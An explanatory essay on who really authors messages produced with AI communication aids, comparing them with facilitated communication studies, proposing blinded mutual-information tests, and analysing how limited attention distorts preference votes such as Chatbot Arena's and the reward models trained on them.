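Jokes are a good test of how much control people will trade for speed, because a late joke usually fails. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) built four joke-writing aids and tried them with five AAC users. One let users select keywords and parts of the conversation to joke about. At the other extreme, "Full-auto" listened to the conversation and produced a joke, which the user could speak, edit or replace.

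The researchers conclude that AAC users will give up control when timing is critical, but their evidence is mixed. Only four of the five users tried Full-auto, and two of those liked it best because it was simple. Another pressed the refresh button at least 24 times, used three suggestions after editing them, and typed all their other jokes themselves. The fourth typed everything, probably because his gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. The aid that let people select parts of the conversation scored best for matching what they meant and for timing, even though it took extra clicks.

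One woman who liked Full-auto used it when the researcher asked for her opinion of pineapple on pizza. It gave her a joke comparing the taste to a "funky dance party in your mouth". The joke let her reply in time, but it doesn't show whether she likes pineapple on pizza. When asked later how well the suggestions had matched her intentions, she said they had both matched and influenced them. If a suggestion can change what someone wants to say, the fact that they accepted it is weak evidence of what they wanted to say before they saw it.

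A model trained on the user's own words should suit that user better. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Valencia and colleagues, 2025) tested this on its lead author, who has used AAC full-time for over a decade. He recorded his side of conversations for seven months, trained a model on them, and used its suggestions every day for three months. At its best, the model wrote in his style and suited the conversation. But it also inserted culturally specific expressions at the wrong moments and risked repeating private remarks in public. While recording, he had censored himself because he knew the model would learn from everything he said, so the training data left out some of what he would otherwise have said.

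He could produce seven months of conversation to train on because he has only minor motor difficulties. The German man wrote about 5,800 characters, or little more than 1,000 words, on his 44 good days. The people who most need a well-fitted prior to interpret their signals have the least text to build one from. Older emails and diaries can help, but they describe the person's life before the illness or early in it. SPICA can also draw on carers' journals, which record the carer's view of the user.

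### When the right words are missing

These designs differ most when the model fails to offer what the user wants to say.

| Design | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Dasher | Steer into smaller boxes, which takes longer |
| SpeakFaster | Spell a word, replace a word or type the whole sentence |
| Full-auto jokes | Ask for another joke, edit the suggestion or type one |
| "Wizard" jokes | Pick other keywords or ask for more jokes, without any way to edit them |
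| SPICA | Ask the other person to clarify, or go back to their usual device |

Dasher slows down the most gradually as its predictions get worse. Every letter always has a box, so the user can write a badly predicted sentence in the same way as any other, but it takes longer. SpeakFaster can also produce any sentence within its ten-word limit, but when its predictions fail, the user first has to type the initials and read five wrong suggestions. In the phone tests, a few of the unscripted replies took more actions than typing them letter by letter would have.

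With the Wizard, clicking on a joke speaks it immediately, so a joke that is almost right is spoken without changes. SPICA's fourth option, asking the other person what they meant, can mislead that person. It is the user's quickest response when none of the three replies fits, even if the question was clear, so the other person could easily conclude that the user had not understood.

SpeakFaster and SPICA also depend on remote servers. Of the seven AAC users interviewed for the joke study, four strongly preferred software that works offline. If the connection drops, the user needs a keyboard or letter board that still works, and enough practice to use it.

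*It's Complicated* proposes reducing the language model's influence when the user starts making more corrections. In Dasher, even a small reduction limits the damage from a bad prior. Suppose the program fills 90% of each column according to the model and shares the other 10% equally among 27 symbols. A letter that the model predicts well then takes at most 0.15 bits more than before, and no letter takes more than about 8 bits, however improbable the model makes it, so rare names and sudden changes of subject stay within reach.

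However, the number of corrections is a poor guide when users are tired, because they may stop correcting mistakes, and the software would register this as an improvement. The same paper suggests offering tired users longer predictions, even whole sentences. This would save effort, but the model would fill in the most text when the user was least likely to object. When the paper appeared, nobody had tested either idea with AAC users.

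The paper's suggestions for evaluation would catch some of these failures. Researchers would record when users accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant, test the system with rare words and names, and ask users to rate their past messages on how well each one expressed what they meant and how much control they had. Rating takes effort too, but users can do it later, when they are less tired. Recording the user's own selections separately from the model's text would also help show who wrote a message. The same question arose decades earlier with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the typist's hand or arm.

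## Facilitated communication and tests of who wrote a message

In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand, wrist or elbow over a keyboard or letterboard while they pick out letters. Most users are autistic or have an intellectual disability, and speak little or not at all. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia, and Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University popularised it in the United States in the early 1990s. Its supporters believed that many of these people had language but could not control their movements well enough to express it. The helper would steady the hand and hold back impulsive typing, then withdraw physical support as the user improved, according to *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a defence of the method.

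People who had never spoken a sentence appeared to type fluent ones, and those around them acted on the messages. Lance McLemore, an AAC user who criticised the method at a conference held by Communication Matters (2026), notes that some messages falsely accused people of crimes.

### Showing the user and the helper different pictures

Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center, an institution in New York State, took up the method in 1991 and were soon using it with 25 autistic people. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*, tested the 12 most competent of these users with nine staff who helped them. They asked each user to type the names of familiar objects in pictures, under three conditions:

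- The user saw a picture that the helper could not see, and typed with the helper's support.
- The user saw a picture and typed without being touched.
- The user and the helper each saw a picture, and the user typed with support. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different, but a screen kept each person from seeing the other's.

When the pictures differed, the only correct names were for the ones the helpers saw. If the user had a picture of a key and the helper had a picture of a cup, the pair might type "cup" but never "key". Judges who did not know the method found no clear correct answer to the user's picture in 180 trials, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an account on a website critical of the method. (That count presumably leaves out trials where both saw the same picture, since pairs did name some of those correctly.)

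The researchers had expected to show that the method worked. They chose helpers who believed in it, used everyday objects, kept the sessions short and gave breaks. They also asked the users for consent through facilitated typing, and all 12 typed that they agreed. Given the results, the helpers probably wrote those replies too, but the researchers had also asked parents, guardians or a consent committee for consent.

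More practice did not help in another experiment from the same year. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training. The helpers could not see or hear the test questions. Some helpers reported new abilities during the training sessions, but none of the 21 people showed unexpected literacy in the tests.

A 2014 systematic review concluded that the helpers overwhelmingly wrote the messages, and a 2018 review found no new evidence that the disabled users wrote them. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) list the American Psychological Association and the main international society for augmentative and alternative communication among the bodies that advise against or prohibit the method. In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, Faure, Legou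 and Gepner (2021) used motion sensors to argue that one user contributed to his messages, but they accept that most controlled studies went against the method.

### How a helper can write without knowing it

The results devastated the helpers at O.D. Heck. In *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) say that helpers seem genuinely unaware that they are writing the messages and are surprised when they see the evidence.

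The usual explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which people who expect a movement make it slightly without noticing. The same effect moves the pointer on a Ouija board. A helper who expects the word "cup" might resist the user's hand a little less when it drifts towards the "c". Both hands are moving, so the helper can easily attribute the whole movement to the user. After "cu", the helper expects a "p" even more strongly and pushes towards it more readily. The helper's knowledge of English and of the situation acts like the language model in a typing aid, so even random drift in the user's hand can become a sensible sentence.

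Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the helper judges the method by the text it produces. A fluent and affectionate message seems to prove that the user can write. If a doubtful helper asks the user who is typing, the user's answer is typed with the same help. Wheeler and colleagues noted that facilitated messages would rarely contradict the helpers' assumptions about facilitated communication. Only a question whose answer the helper doesn't know can show which of them is writing.

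### Letterboards without touch

In newer versions of the method, such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a letterboard, gives verbal prompts or gestures, and reads out what the user points to, without touching the user. The helper could still influence the user by moving the board, speaking or gesturing. More than 100 clinics and schools teach these versions, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026).

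*Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that some letterboard users write their own messages. Nine autistic people aged 14 to 26, each with more than two years of practice, wore eye-tracking glasses while a familiar assistant read them an article and asked 24 questions about it. The participants pointed to roughly one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct for the words they spelled. On average, they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, typically about half a second earlier. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

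Jaswal and colleagues argue that secret cues could not produce this pattern. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters, and the user would have to notice the cue, interpret it and act on it, about once a second for more than 20 letters in a row. Like people who type independently, the users also paused longer between words than within them and were faster with common letter pairs than with rare ones.

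This is decent evidence against a separate cue for every letter, but weaker evidence about who chose the words. Because English spelling is predictable, a user who can spell might need a cue only at the start of a word, and could finish "sunflower" alone after the first few letters. A pause before each new word could mean that the user is planning the word or waiting for a hint. The assistant was also not blinded. She had read the article aloud, and 13 or 14 of the 24 questions asked for a particular word or had one right answer. She also sometimes said a word aloud before the user had finished spelling it. Answers to open questions are harder to explain by cueing. One user, asked to name something he had to wait for, spelled "Waiting for my dream girl". To cue that answer, the assistant would have had to make it up and convey it without anyone noticing.

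Jaswal and colleagues give two reasons for not testing users with a picture that the assistant can't see. Speaking children get years of practice in telling adults things the adults don't already know, while nonspeaking children get very little, and an unfamiliar test may make autistic people anxious. These are fair reasons why a user might type nothing or the wrong word, but they don't explain why pairs at O.D. Heck typed the name of the picture that only the helper had seen. Jaswal's laboratory accepts in its *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* that such results show an assistant can influence a user, and it recommends reducing the assistant's role until the user can spell without anyone holding the board.

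*A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication* (Beals, 2021) rejects the study's conclusion. In The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity*, Beals and Ralf Schlosser, another critic, call this line of work an indirect substitute for testing authorship. *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people* proposes a simple reading test that needs no helper. A researcher hands the person a note asking whether they want to watch a video or go outside, and sees whether they fetch the tablet.

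*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Shane and colleagues, 2026) found no controlled authorship tests of the newer methods that met its criteria, although 5,856 publications mentioned the methods. It recommends that people stop using the methods until they pass such tests. Jaswal told The Transmitter that the criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye tracking, movement analysis and studies of writing style. A blinded study of a mother and her son found no evidence that the son was writing. It was due to appear in 2018, but the journal never published it because the mother withdrew her consent.

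An empty review shows that the letterboard methods lack good evidence, not that every user has failed. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, who defend the methods, call for more research in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing* (2026), but The Transmitter quotes them as saying that more picture tests "are not what we have in mind". This is a strange position, because they claim only that some users write their own messages, and one user who could reliably name pictures hidden from the assistant would be enough to prove that. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their commentary, favours testing a large group by several methods, including hidden pictures, to find the people for whom the letterboard methods work.

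### How far AI aids resemble facilitated communication

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in communication aids raise the same doubts about authorship. They had ChatGPT supply one side of a conversation, as a communication aid might if it listened to the other speaker and replied automatically. The speaker complained about the rain and mentioned a pub crawl on Friday. ChatGPT sympathised about the weather, said the plan sounded like fun, and asked whether the pubs had been chosen. The exchange was pleasant, but a person using such an aid would have contributed nothing to it, and the other speaker would not have learned what that person thought about the rain or the pubs, or whether they wanted to go.

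In the second example, someone tells ChatGPT that the user is a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City, and asks it to speak for her. Each time the person types "next", it produces another friendly remark about one of these subjects. The remarks may suit her, but if a carer wrote the profile, they express the carer's beliefs about her in the first person, much as a helper's typing did in facilitated communication.

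The resemblance to facilitated communication is closest when the model has a strong prior, the user's signal is weak or absent, and the resulting message is fluent. A listener can't tell from the message alone how much of it came from the user. People who wrote the user's profile may be especially easy to convince that the message is the user's, because it agrees with what they already believed about the user.

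The comparison fails for a user who can read the suggestions and reject them through a signal that the software doesn't control. *Let's Look Before We Leap* (Zisk and Niemeijer, 2025) points out that a literate user can check the model's text and decide whether saving effort is worth a change in tone. The man with ALS who used SpeakFaster chose the first letters of his words himself, read five suggested sentences and could spell out any word the model got wrong. At O.D. Heck, users needed the helper's hands even to refuse. Griffiths and colleagues also don't claim that every aid with a language model has this problem, and they see real benefits in using such models carefully.

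Being able to reject a suggestion protects users only if they understand the suggestion and have the energy to object. A child who is still learning to read may not know what the device has just said. Griffiths and colleagues worry that children who always get adult sentences will miss chances to work out what they themselves think.

Doubting too readily that people wrote their own messages also does harm. Zisk, who uses AAC, notes that people already assume AAC users are not the source of their own messages. The writer Gavin Clifton, another AAC user, told the Communication Matters conference that people hear his slow, robotic voice and talk to the person next to him instead. Testing the software is therefore better than generally suspecting its users, and software is much easier to test than a human helper.

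### A blinded test for an AI aid

The design used at O.D. Heck applies quite directly to an AI aid. The derivation below uses invented numbers and does not describe a published experiment.

The language model takes the helper's place. The context, meaning the conversation so far and any stored profile, takes the place of the helper's picture. The tester privately gives the user a message to convey and feeds the aid a context that suggests either the same message or a different one. The test has two parts:

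1. Keep the context fixed and vary the user's signal. If the output hardly changes, the user has little control over it.
2. Keep the signal fixed and vary the context. If the output changes a lot, the context is deciding what the user appears to say.

Mutual information puts both results in bits. Write U for the user's signal, C for the context and O for the output. In a given context c, the user's contribution is

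I(U; O | C = c) = H(O | C = c) − H(O | U, C = c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the output before the signal is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Swapping U and C gives the contribution of the context when the signal is fixed.

Suppose a friend invites the user out on Friday, and the aid can answer "yes" or "no". The friend sounds cheerful in one context and complains about the rain in the other. The tester has the user signal yes in a random half of the trials and no in the rest. Aid A mostly follows the user's signal, while aid B mostly follows the friend's mood.

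| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful friend: says "yes" if the user signals yes / no | 90% / 10% | 95% / 85% |
| Gloomy friend: says "yes" if the user signals yes / no | 90% / 10% | 15% / 5% |
| Bits from the user, with the context fixed | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Bits from the context, with the signal fixed | 0 | 0.54 |

With a cheerful friend, aid B outputs "yes" 90% of the time overall, an entropy of 0.469 bits. Knowing the user's signal leaves an average of 0.448 bits, so the user contributes about 0.02 bits. When the signal is fixed at yes, aid B outputs "yes" in 95% of cheerful contexts and 15% of gloomy ones. If both contexts are equally common, the output has an entropy of 0.993 bits, and knowing the context leaves 0.448, so the context contributes about 0.54 bits. The user's contribution to ChatGPT's side of the pub conversation would be exactly zero, because there was no signal to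 vary.

Ordinary accuracy figures would barely distinguish the two aids. Suppose that in daily life the user wants to go out 90% of the time when the friend is cheerful, and wants to stay in 90% of the time when the friend is gloomy. Aid A is right 90% of the time and aid B 87% of the time. But aid B reaches 87% by guessing what the user usually wants, and it is wrong 85% of the time when the user wants something else. The tester therefore has to assign messages at random instead of waiting for natural ones. The tester should also include unusual messages, since Zisk and Niemeijer say that AAC users often want to say things a model rates as unlikely.

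Ten trials are enough to tell the two aids apart if the user signals the answer that the context makes unlikely in each one. Aid A would get about nine right and aid B one or two. If the tester requires at least five correct answers, aid B would pass about once in a hundred attempts, and aid A would almost never fail. Estimating the number of bits precisely takes more trials, because chance matches inflate the estimate. With 20 trials, this inflation averages roughly 0.04 bits, which is more than aid B's true score. Testers can estimate this inflation by shuffling the signals among the outputs and repeating the calculation.

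For an aid that turns a few keywords into one sentence, the tester can record the user's signals once and replay them with hundreds of different contexts, without further effort from the user. This would be impossible with a human helper. But the user has to be present to test an aid that offers a list of replies, because their choice depends on what is in the list.

Real aids produce sentences as well as "yes" and "no". One way to test these is to show each output to a judge who knows the possible messages but not which one the user was assigned, and ask the judge to guess. The mutual information between the assigned messages and the guesses is a lower bound on how much of the message got through, because a judge can lose information but can't add any.

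The user's signal can also be wrong. If their switch misfires one time in ten, the output of aid A matches the intended answer 82% of the time, and the information it carries about what the user meant falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. The tester should measure the software separately from the whole chain from switch to output, because a faulty switch could make a good aid look bad. It also helps to have the user convey some of the same messages on their usual device, without the language model. This shows whether they understood the task and partly answers the defenders' complaint that an unfamiliar test can hide a person's abilities.

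These figures measure how much control the user has over a message's meaning, but not over its wording. A user who picks from a list of ready-made replies may get across exactly what they meant, even though the model wrote every word. That may be fine for telling a friend about Friday, but it may not be in an exam, and speakers at the Communication Matters conference suggested an "exam mode" that switches off generative AI.

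The same numbers show how much anyone can learn from what the aid says. Suppose a carer, or an assistant that keeps a record of the user's preferences, initially thinks yes and no are equally likely. If aid A says "yes" to the cheerful friend, the chance that the user signalled yes rises to 90%, but if aid B says it, the chance rises only to 53%.

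## Chatbot Arena votes and the limits on learning from comparisons

Even when a user's answers reach the assistant unaltered, it needs a minimum number of them to learn what the user wants. Suppose it must learn ten things about the user, each with two possibilities, such as whether they like the window open at night. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, or preference profiles. Identifying one of M equally likely profiles takes log₂ M bits, which is 10 bits here, so ten perfect yes/no answers are enough.

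Real answers contain errors, and the assistant may accept a small risk of picking the wrong profile. Fano's inequality gives the minimum in that case. If I is the total mutual information between the answers and the profile, in bits, then

P(wrong profile) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

To pick the right one of 1,024 profiles at least 90% of the time, the assistant needs at least 8 bits. The German man's yes/no answers carried at most 0.43 bits each, so he would have to give at least 19. The earlier figure of 23 answers, for a list of 1,000 changes to his care, was higher because it covered the full 10 bits. Choosing each question based on his previous answers can't lower the minimum of 19, because the inequality still holds.

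The minimum grows slowly with the number of profiles. Twenty two-way preferences make about a million profiles, but the minimum is still only 40 answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) cites a related result for a learner that sees examples of good responses. The learner's shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, divided by the number of examples. A good prior lowers the minimum further. But if none of the profiles fits the person, no number of answers will find one that does.

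### Close pairs and hidden differences

The figure of 0.43 bits assumes that the man knew his answer and only had trouble sending it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies the step before that, when a person looks at two options and decides which is better. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing the first option, ln[p/(1 − p)], are

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the true difference in value, which the person would see after considering everything relevant. β is the attention they give to the pair, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing whichever option comes first. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

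The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort. When evidence is harder to get, β is smaller and the true difference affects the choice less. Xing presents the formula as a simplification that the theory motivates but does not prove.

A comparison can be hard because the answers are almost equally good, or because readers miss a large difference between them. Suppose two answers to a medical question are both correct, and one is slightly clearer. The true difference Δ is 0.2 and the reader takes it in fully, so β is 1. In another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose in fluent, confident prose. Here Δ is 4, but only a reader who checks the leaflet would notice, so β is 0.05. In both cases βΔ is 0.2, and people choose the better answer 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore gives both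 pairs the same small gap in score, although choosing the wrong answer in the second pair could kill someone.

The voting website Chatbot Arena has run into this problem. Arena, the company behind it, had collected more than 82 million votes by the end of June 2026 (Arena, 2026). In July, it added an optional ranking that also counts factual accuracy, explaining that checking claims by hand is slow and that votes may not reflect errors. AI search agents checked over 2 million claims from about 170,000 of the site's match-ups between models. Models' accuracy scores were only weakly related to their popularity with voters. Some voters may have noticed the errors and preferred the answer anyway, but many probably never checked.

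### What an even split can mean

If β and η are both zero, the person picks either option with equal probability. Each vote then has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, but its mutual information with the true difference is zero. An assistant that chose the questions with the most unpredictable answers would keep asking for this comparison and learn nothing about the true difference.

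When attention is low but not zero, and there is no default tendency, one answer carries about

β² Var(Δ) / (8 ln 2) bits

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the true difference under the assistant's prior. Suppose the assistant thinks that Δ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With β at 0.2, each answer carries about 0.007 bits. Halving β cuts that to a quarter.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't separate attention from value, because the votes only reveal the total, η + βΔ. If people choose one option 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4. They could be giving full attention to a difference of 0.4, or a tenth of their attention to a difference of 4. The options could also be equally good, with people slightly inclined to pick the first one. Asking again with the order reversed would expose this inclination, because it would then favour the other option. But reversing the order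 wouldn't expose a taste for short or confident answers, and a reward model would treat that taste as part of the answer's value.

Arena lets voters call a tie, which can mean either "these are equally good" or "I can't tell". Giving someone who selects options slowly a separate button for each could help a little, and either answer would still take only one selection. This wouldn't catch the dangerous dose if the person didn't know there was anything to check.

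### How many answers it takes to settle one pair

Suppose the assistant only wants to know which of two options is better. Write d for the size of the true difference, b for the attention, and a for the acceptable chance of error. With no default tendency and b known, Xing shows that the number of independent answers n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2a)² / (b²d²)

If b times d is 0.2 and the assistant accepts a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 4 × 0.81/0.04, or about 81 answers. If attention halves, b times d falls to 0.1 and the minimum rises to about 324, four times as many.

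These are minimums for any method, and the real numbers are higher. The assistant's best method here is to go with the majority of the user's answers, which takes about 270 answers in the first case to get the error rate down to 5%. At one answer a minute, the user would spend four and a half hours on a single pair.

Even that is optimistic for a single user, because the calculation treats the answers as independent, as they might be if they came from 270 different people. One person who overlooked the dangerous dose the first time would probably overlook it again, so asking repeatedly would mostly produce the same wrong answer. The assistant would do better to point out the dose and ask once more.

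### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank options in the wrong order, even when in every comparison most people choose correctly. Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be short answers that differ by one obvious mistake, while A might be a long answer that takes effort to compare with either.

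The table uses one of the cases Xing mentions, with equal numbers of votes on each pair. The last column comes from solving the Bradley-Terry equations for these votes.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Votes for the better option | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

A wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so an assistant trained on them would favor B. More votes would only reduce the uncertainty in these scores, leaving the order wrong.

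*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why a Bradley-Terry fit can rank B above A even though A wins their direct comparison. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks options by their average share of the vote, like the Borda count used in some elections. A averages 60%. B loses narrowly to A but beats C so heavily that it averages 64%. C's obvious mistake therefore raises B's score above A's, though the mistake has nothing to do with whether A is better than B.

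When a user answers slowly, the assistant will have few comparisons for each option, so one win over a terrible alternative can more easily dominate an option's score.

### Testing for uneven attention in Arena votes

Bradley-Terry scores must be consistent around any loop of comparisons. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 2 above C, A must score 3 above C. In the example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C, but they are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in the 57,477 Arena votes that would have taken the German man about two years to produce.

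Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes between them. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, all connected through comparisons. The cyclic share, which is the proportion of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Because chance alone produces some inconsistency, Xing also simulated 2,000 sets of votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Their cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and few had a share as high as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

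This is good evidence that no single set of scores fully describes the votes, but weaker evidence that attention is the reason. Xing points out that combining votes from different people on different prompts can also create cycles, and that Arena chose which models to pair. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to p = 0.06. When Xing split the votes by subject, the excess was largest for coding, where judging an answer takes a lot of effort, but even that could have been due to chance. There was no excess for mathematics, which fits the attention explanation less well because a wrong proof can be at least as hard to spot as a bug.

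The misfit is also small, at about 0.0013 bits per vote after allowing for noise. The votes would contain no cycles if everyone had paid equally little attention to every pair, so a small misfit doesn't show that the voters were paying attention.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, offer a different explanation for votes that nearly cancel out. They analysed about 89,000 newer decisive votes on 52 models in 116 languages. About 72% of these votes were offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. Voters seemed to agree much more within a language. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. An even split could therefore come from two groups of attentive people who want different things.

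Some of that agreement is probably an artefact, because Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, and accepted groups with as few as 50 votes. They also didn't know who cast which vote, so they couldn't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. An assistant that learns from a single user doesn't have to account for disagreement between people. If that user's answers split evenly, it is probably because the options are close, the difference is hard to see, the signal is poor, or the person has changed their mind.

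### Slow answers and shallow judgement

Xing's attention term does not depend on how long someone takes to press a switch. One person may think carefully about a pair of responses, form a firm preference, and then need a minute to enter a choice that may be recorded wrongly. Another may click every few seconds without reading to the end. An assistant that treats both kinds of error as the same noise will misjudge both people.

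Some rough numbers show how different the two are. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pieces of work of different quality, and each person's choice matched the majority of the others 66% of the time. Suppose the majority was always right. The table compares judgements that are right 66% of the time with judgements that are right 95% of the time. Each kind is sent either with a mouse that never fails or with the German man's speller, which registered the intended answer 86.6% of the time.

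| Judgement | Bits per answer, sent by mouse | Bits per answer, sent by speller |
|---|---|---|
| Right 66% of the time | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.71 | 0.34 |

A careful judge using the speller conveys about four times as much information per answer as a typical rater with a mouse. Repeating a question can correct a misfire, but correcting an error caused by a hidden difference between the options requires explaining them better. The German man matched practice tones before each session, which measured how reliably he could signal, separately from his opinions. An assistant could have used that measurement to allow for misfires when it interpreted his answers.

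Doctors face the same problem when they test thinking in people who can barely move. *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Lulé, Hörner and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard cognitive test for ALS, adapted so that people could answer it through an EEG speller. Speller users had eight minutes, instead of the usual 90 seconds, to name four-letter words that begin with "G". The usual version of the test also corrects its word-fluency score for slow movement, according to *Sensitivity and Specificity of the ECAS in Parkinson's Disease*. Among 40 healthy people, scores on the speller and paper versions agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.64). The six participants with ALS were too few to give a clear result, and none was locked in.

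Slow answers are poor evidence of how well a person can think. Lulé and colleagues note that doctors often regard locked-in patients as having dementia without valid data on their thinking. Assuming that such patients have no cognitive difficulty would also be careless, since about half of people with ALS have some, usually mild, and 5–15% develop dementia.

A disability can also lower attention indirectly. The German man would have had to remember the first chatbot answer while listening to the second. He couldn't skim them or look back to check a dose. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that makes comparison easier by breaking long answers into separate claims and highlighting the ones that correspond. The highlights appear when the reader hovers over a claim, so they don't help someone who is listening. But a voice could read out only the claims on which the two answers differ, which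 would leave much less to remember.

Response times can help to distinguish close pairs from clear ones, at least for people who move easily. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used this to learn image preferences better than from choices alone. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. A choice revealed almost nothing about how big the difference between the bars was, but the response time revealed a little, about 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

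That gap of 0.8 seconds would be hard to find in the timing of someone who uses a switch. When a computer highlights options in turn, the response time depends mainly on where the chosen option comes in the sequence. Muscle weakness and tiredness add further delays. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats the link between response time and strength of preference as complicated even for ordinary raters. An assistant that applied the same link unchanged to a switch user could mistake a delay caused by tiredness for a weak preference. Gaze is similarly hard to interpret. In the bar experiment, people tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, but a person who types by gaze also has to look at an option to select it.

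### When one considered answer is worth more than many quick ones

It is worth thinking longer about an answer that takes longer to send. The accuracies in this table are invented, but they rise with thinking time roughly as they would if a person gathered evidence at a steady rate.

| Thinking time | Judgements that are right | Bits per answer | Bits per minute if sending takes 1 second | Bits per minute if sending takes 1 minute |
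|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 65% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 20 seconds | 78% | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 1 minute | 91% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 2 minutes | 97% | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Someone using a mouse loses almost nothing by answering after five seconds instead of twenty, because the next question comes immediately, but someone who needs a minute to send an answer conveys more than four times as much by thinking for a minute first. This is consistent with research on simple perceptual decisions. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives a formula for the decision time that earns the most reward per minute. For a given error rate, that time is a fixed multiple of the delay built into each trial.

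*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* explains that a person should answer quickly when the evidence is very clear or when there is none to find, and think longer when the evidence is somewhere in between. The assistant can't always tell in advance which kind of question it is asking, but it can at least avoid setting a time limit that forces a slow user to guess.

Developers have also found that careful labeling matters more than the number of labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller starting set barely improved its reward models. Performance improved steadily when people and AI systems checked the comparisons first. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them, still far more than one slow user could ever answer.

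For such a user, the effort of answering a question is best measured in time, including the time spent reading or listening. *Beyond Labels* (2026) measures questions by the information they yield per second of a person's time. The time its volunteers took to pick one item from a set grew in proportion to the size of the set. A switch user would also need time to send the choice, which could easily take longer than making it.

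More detailed feedback can be worth the extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked brought the average to only 455 seconds, because they spent most of the time reading. With the marks, each annotation yielded about ten training comparisons instead of one.

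A person who makes one selection a minute would need about 19 more selections to mark the start and end of each disliked passage. The task would take about 27 minutes instead of 8, but each training comparison would take less than 3 minutes instead of 8. This is partly because the software creates an extra comparison from each marked passage, so those comparisons also contain an automated guess about what the person would have liked better.

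## Learning one person's preferences from a few chosen questions

Fano's inequality sets a minimum number of answers that any method needs to learn a person's preferences. Most methods use far more because they pick questions at random, often including ones whose answers were already predictable. An assistant needs fewer answers if it chooses each question based on the earlier ones, and it can need far fewer if it also assumes that a new user resembles people who have already answered thousands of questions. If the user doesn't resemble them, the assistant can do worse with that assumption than without it.

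### Why the most uncertain question can be the worst one

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed the approach for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their software describes how someone likes a car to drive as a list of weights, perhaps one for speed and another for distance from other cars. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible lists, shows the person two short drives, and asks which is better. It then lowers the probability of every list that made the answer unlikely. It builds the next pair of drives so that the answer should remove as much of the remaining probability as possible, a rule called volume removal. In driving simulations, this method found the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

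Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Let p be the chance that the person picks the first drive, averaged over all the lists still in play. The rule gives a pair the score

1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

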